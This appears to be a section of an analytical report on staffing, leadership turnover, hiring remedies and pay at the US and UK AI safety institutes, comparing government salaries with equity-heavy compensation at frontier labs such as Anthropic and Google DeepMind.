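Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, started as the center's director on a Monday in April 2026, and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to the Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). Officials objected to his time at Anthropic, which had been in a bitter dispute with the administration. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, also citing the Post, adds that the White House had only just realised he had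 worked there.

Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported the Commerce Department's milder version, that it chose Chris Fall for the job while Burns was still completing his entry paperwork. Both versions would worry a potential recruit, but the Post's is worse for the center. Burns had the frontier lab experience that the center most needs, and if the Post is right, he lost the job because of part of that experience. The objection may have been to Anthropic alone, since nobody seems to have objected to his time at OpenAI.

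Fall resigned in July, after three months. A Commerce official quoted in Axios' *Scoop* said that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. It had not named one by November, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, was running both the center and NIST.

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report in The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News reported in November that other staff had left the center too. Critics feared the White House would interfere with the center's findings, while others thought being closer to the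 president might bring it more money.

By then the center had stopped recruiting. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams, all marked "not hiring at this time". The only route it still mentions is a research associateship that the National Academies run, with two application rounds a year. Congress had not approved the money for the center's 34 new posts, which may be the only reason it stopped recruiting. AISI had no open technical jobs in late November either, but its team was already in place.

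### Proposed remedies

Mahmood wants Congress to let agency heads or their chief AI officers hire up to 20 AI experts each, outside the normal hiring rules and pay ranges. The Pentagon already has a similar power. This would legally allow the center to pay a few people much more, but it would still need the money, since twenty experts at a million dollars each would cost twice its current budget. Recruits from the labs would also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies, which Mahmood sees as a separate deterrent.

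The Federation of American Scientists' *A NIST Foundation to Support the Agency's AI Mandate* proposes that Congress create an independent charity that could accept private donations and, among other things, pay for fellowships generous enough to compete with AI companies. The model is the CDC Foundation, which has raised $2.2 billion since 1995 for programmes linked to the US public health agency.

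The proposal acknowledges that this model could give donors influence over the work they fund. Coca-Cola gave the CDC Foundation money for research on obesity and diet, and the National Football League allegedly tried to influence who would receive a brain injury research grant it was funding. The center's richest potential donors include the companies whose models it tests and their shareholders. The federation would make donors disclose their interests and keep them out of decisions about projects. Even so, a fellow whose salary came from an AI company's donation would be in an awkward position when testing that company's model.

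LawAI favours a reserve of outside experts whom the government could call up in a crisis. They would get security clearances in advance, train together and serve for short periods, with pay and job protection like those of military reservists. LawAI argues that employing hundreds of specialists permanently at market salaries would cost too much and probably be impossible under the pay ceilings. It adds that people who stay in the field have more current knowledge. Mahmood proposes a similar Tech Force Reserve, whose members could work for the government for up to 130 days a year without leaving their companies. He suggests $100 million for a version at the Pentagon.

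The cost argument is convincing for a staff of hundreds, but the center could do a great deal with a few dozen people. Its work is also fairly steady, because companies keep releasing models that need testing. Reservists could help after a serious cyberattack, but they would be a poor substitute for staff who test models all year. LawAI itself treats crisis response as a different problem from filling permanent jobs. It also warns that employers may refuse to release their experts in an emergency, when those employers need them most, and that many of the experts hold shares that would create conflicts of interest.

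None of these schemes would make a job at the center more secure. Mahmood also recommends that Congress establish the center in law, partly to protect its work from changes of administration. That might reassure researchers considering a four-year appointment, although a president could presumably still remove a director within days of being appointed.

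## What frontier labs pay and what recruits give up

The highest ordinary salaries at both institutes are just under $200,000. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff costs averaged about $1.28 million per employee, annualized. Nearly two-thirds of that was equity, which is hard to compare with a salary.

### How equity works

Lab employees usually get a salary and equity, and often a bonus. The equity vests, meaning that employees earn it by staying with the company, typically over about four years. It comes either as restricted stock units, which turn into shares once they vest, or as options, which let the employee buy shares at a fixed price, normally their value on the day of the award.

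Suppose a lab gives a researcher $2 million in stock units over four years. That adds $500,000 a year to the salary if the share price stays the same. If the price triples and the researcher leaves for the government after two years, they keep shares worth $3 million and forfeit another $3 million. Someone who turned the lab job down at the start would have given up the whole grant.

Press reports of huge pay packages usually give the full amount, including equity that the recruit may never earn. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) mentions a researcher who joined Meta on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion and left after a year.

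### Anthropic's costs

Anthropic published its staff costs on 2 November 2026 in an amended S-1, the document American companies file before first selling shares to the public. It spent just over $1.7 billion on 5,300 employees in the third quarter, or about $321,000 each. According to *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the filing, $1.1 billion of this was equity and the rest was salaries, bonuses, benefits and the company's payroll taxes. Over a full year, that would come to about $830,000 per employee in equity and $450,000 in everything else.

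Neither figure is a typical researcher's pay. The 5,300 employees include lawyers and sales staff, who may earn less than researchers, but a few very large awards can raise the average well above what most people get. The headcount is also from the end of the quarter. Anthropic's staff had grown fivefold since the end of 2024, so it probably had fewer people for most of the quarter and spent somewhat more on each.

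The equity figure is an accounting cost that leaves out most of what employees gain when the share price rises, because American companies generally value an award on the day they make it and spread that value over the vesting period. Anthropic priced its shares at $83 for their stock market debut on 19 November, while its employees' options let them buy at an average of $2.91. At those prices, an employee with 10,000 options could pay $29,100 for shares worth $830,000.

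Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* that Anthropic's employees hold about $232 billion in equity, an average of $44 million each. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO Price Values Employee Equity Pool at $232.5 Billion* (2026), the total includes 1.03 billion unvested stock units. These were worth about $85 billion, more than a third of the total, and employees will lose them if they leave before the units vest. The total is also before tax and the $5.2 billion that employees would have to pay to exercise their options.

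The $44 million mostly reflects how much the company's value rose after employees received their awards, so it is a poor guide to what a new recruit gives up by choosing the government. Someone who turned down Anthropic in 2023 missed that rise, but a recruit today would receive equity at roughly the current price. The $1.28 million a year is a better guide to what that recruit gives up, though it could be far too high or too low if the share price changes. On the first day of trading the price reached $115.10, 39 per cent above the offer price.

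Anthropic can also hire on a scale that neither government can match. Between the end of 2024 and September 2026, it added an average of about 200 people a month, twice AISI's entire staff. AISI's annual budget of about $80 million would cover Anthropic's staff costs for a little over four days.

### Google DeepMind in London

Google DeepMind is the best local comparison for AISI because it is a frontier lab headquartered in the same city. The *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* for DeepMind's British company gives "staff costs and other related costs" of £1,011.9 million in 2024, up from £826.2 million in 2023. It does not break the total down into salaries, equity and other costs.

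The accounts do not give a number of employees either, because other companies in the Alphabet group formally employ DeepMind's staff. FutureSearch, which tried to forecast the number, found none in the accounts for any year from 2019 to 2024. *Demis Hassabis should be knighted*, an article on a personal website, guesses that DeepMind had about 2,200 staff in Britain in 2024. At that number, the cost would be about £460,000 per employee. It would be £506,000 with 2,000 staff and £405,000 with 2,500.

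These are rough estimates, and "other related costs" could include items that aren't pay. But DeepMind would have needed about 7,000 British staff to bring its average cost per employee down to AISI's maximum salary of £145,000.

### Government and lab pay compared

The table converts pounds at $1.33, the May 2026 rate. The Anthropic figures are third-quarter costs multiplied by four.

| Job or measure | US dollars a year | What it includes |
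|---|---|---|
| AISI level 5, 2026 | $140,000–$153,000 | Base salary and allowance |
| AISI level 7, 2026 | $193,000 | Base salary and allowance |
| US federal ceiling (GS-15), 2026 | $197,200 | Salary with locality payment |
| Anthropic average without equity, 2026 | $450,000 | Salary, bonus, benefits and payroll taxes |
| Anthropic average with equity, 2026 | $1,280,000 | All of the above and the accounting cost of equity |

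The Anthropic rows show what an employee costs the company, while the government rows show only pay. Adding the employer's pension contribution brings AISI's level 7 to about $222,000. At NIST, benefits add about 37 per cent to salaries, which would bring the federal ceiling to about $270,000. On that basis, Anthropic spends roughly twice as much per employee as either government before equity, and about five or six times as much including equity. A government that doubled its salaries would still match only the part of lab pay that does not depend on the share price.

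AISI's pay is high for the British civil service but not clearly higher than US federal pay. The New York Times converted AISI's £145,000 limit to about $195,000, slightly more than the figure in the table but below the federal ceiling. The pound would have to rise above $1.36 for AISI's limit to exceed that ceiling.

At lower levels, the American center pays more. AISI expected to fill its research jobs in May 2026 mainly at level 4, which pays $113,000 to $127,000. NIST budgeted $143,913 for most of the researchers it wanted to add.

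Pensions do not obviously change this. AISI pays about £21,600 a year ($29,000) into the pension of a level-7 researcher. NIST's benefits would come to about $73,000 for someone at the federal ceiling, but they include health insurance, which matters less to British staff because they have the National Health Service. US federal employees also need five years' service to qualify for the main pension, so a researcher who did only a four-year term at the center would not get it. British civil servants qualify after two years.

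The cost of living is harder to judge. In national price comparisons, a pound usually buys more in Britain than its equivalent in dollars buys in the US, which favours AISI. But London is much more expensive than the rest of the country, and the American center's offices are in or near Washington and San Francisco, which are expensive too.

AISI's pay may compare better with local competitors' than US federal pay does. If DeepMind had about 2,200 British staff, its average cost per employee was about three times AISI's maximum salary. Anthropic's is six and a half times the federal ceiling. The two companies' figures come from different years and may cover different things, so the real difference could be smaller. It also matters only for people who want to stay where they are. Californian pay is the relevant comparison for someone like Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the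 AISI team that attacks models' safeguards. He moved to London after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

### The pay that recruits turned down

Jade Leung took "a big pay cut" when she left OpenAI for the British government in October 2023, according to TIME journalist Perrigo, who did not give either salary. She thought the cut was worth it because decisions about how to govern AI systems should belong to a body that represented the public and was outside the companies building them.

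The New York Times reported that many of AISI's staff had given up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies. It did not name them, give a number or say whether the packages covered one year or several. The claim is plausible for experienced researchers, since four years at Anthropic's average cost per employee would come to about $5 million, but less so for most of the people AISI hires at level 4.

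Some researchers called their time at AISI a "tour of duty", a military term for a fixed period of service. Expecting to return to higher pay makes the sacrifice easier to accept. A researcher who spent two years at level 7 instead of in an average Anthropic job would still give up roughly $2 million before tax. Someone who already worked at a lab would lose more if they had to forfeit unvested shares.

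### Ian Hogarth's shares

Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he became chair of the task force in June 2023. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* sets out the terms. He also had to give up his holdings in Conjecture and Lakera, two smaller AI companies, and he sold his shares in a third, Faculty, although the rules did not require it. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his shares in Stability AI, which makes image generators.

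He sold the shares after he became chair, but at their value on the date of his appointment. He therefore could not profit from anything that happened after that date, including his own decisions.

A chair who owned part of Anthropic would have gained if its models tested well or a rival's tested badly. He would also have known about serious flaws before other investors did. Hogarth deals with some smaller conflicts, such as purchases from companies in which he has an interest, by staying out of the decision. That would not have worked for Anthropic, because testing its models is a central part of the institute's job.

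The sale removed the conflict but cost Hogarth all the later growth in the shares. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and $1.5 trillion when it listed on the stock market. The size of his stake is not public, but shares worth $100,000 at the earlier valuation would have been worth $37.5 million at the later one, or about $19 million if the company had doubled its number of shares in between. Hogarth told The New York Times that the choice had been "expensive" but right, and that it was not trivial for someone with a mortgage.

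He remained a partner at the venture capital firm Plural, on condition that he took no part in its decisions about companies within the institute's scope.

Matt Clifford, who helped to set up the task force, took a full-time job at Anthropic in 2026 while he was chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government research funder. Chemistry World's *Aria chair steps aside after conflict of interest concerns* reports that he resigned as chair within days of announcing the job, after critics raised a possible conflict of interest. According to The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job*, nobody had accused him of doing anything improper.

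Anthropic's stock market listing could make it easier for its employees to join a government institute. They can now sell shares, and many will be rich enough not to need a high salary. But according to Fore, employees other than the founders could sell only up to 10 per cent of their stock on the first day and another 35 per cent after the company reports its 2026 earnings. An employee who joined AISI before then could still have most of their wealth in a company whose models they were supposed to test.

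### Reasons for accepting less

Geoffrey Irving's *Why I joined AISI* gives the fullest explanation of why a senior researcher would leave a lab for AISI. Irving argues that safety research is progressing too slowly compared with AI itself. He thinks governments could help to buy time but need technical advice to do it, and that very few senior researchers were giving it. He therefore thought he could achieve more at AISI than on a lab's safety team.

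Irving also had a more personal reason. Safety work at a lab can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. He thought the benefits often outweighed the risks but was uneasy about the tradeoff, and he called it a relief to do work he was confident was good overall.

The essay does not discuss Irving's salary. The closest it comes is a remark that the food at AISI is acceptable and that there are more important things than free lunch. Irving may not have cared much about the money, or may already have earned enough at OpenAI and DeepMind. Either would make him unusual among the people AISI needs to recruit.

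The essay, which AISI published on its website, ends by inviting readers to apply. Irving writes that he consulted many people before he joined and that all but one thought AISI was the better choice, but he chose whom to consult. Leung and Davies also accepted their offers. Researchers who considered a £145,000 salary and stayed at their labs have had little reason to write about it, so the published accounts show that mission can outweigh pay for some people but not how many.

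### Refusals and departures

AISI does not appear to have published how many people turn down its offers, how long its researchers stay or why they leave. The share of offers that candidates accept, broken down by level and previous employer, would be much better evidence of the effect of pay than recruits' own explanations.

Most of the people known to have left were senior. Nitarshan Rajkumar, the department's only frontier AI researcher when Hogarth arrived, left the civil service in August 2024 after two years, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Adam Beaumont later replaced Ollie Ilott, the first director, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. By November 2026, AISI's *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI* listed Irving and Yarin Gal as former staff.

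Irving started in April 2024, so he stayed for at most about two and a half years. In *Reflections on AISI* he still called the institute "an extremely impactful place to work" and wrote that he would continue to advise it. Leung gave up her full-time post after about three years in government and became vice-chair. Both kept ties with the institute, and stays of two or three years fit the idea of a tour of duty.

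This evidence doesn't show whether AISI loses ordinary researchers because of pay. The £145,000 limit does not apply to its senior leaders, and none of those who left is known to have given salary as a reason. The press would probably not have reported a level-4 researcher leaving after 18 months for a lab that paid several times as much.

There is even less evidence for the American center. Its best-known departures, those of Collin Burns after four days and Chris Fall after three months, apparently had nothing to do with pay. NIST does not appear to publish resignation figures for the center's researchers.
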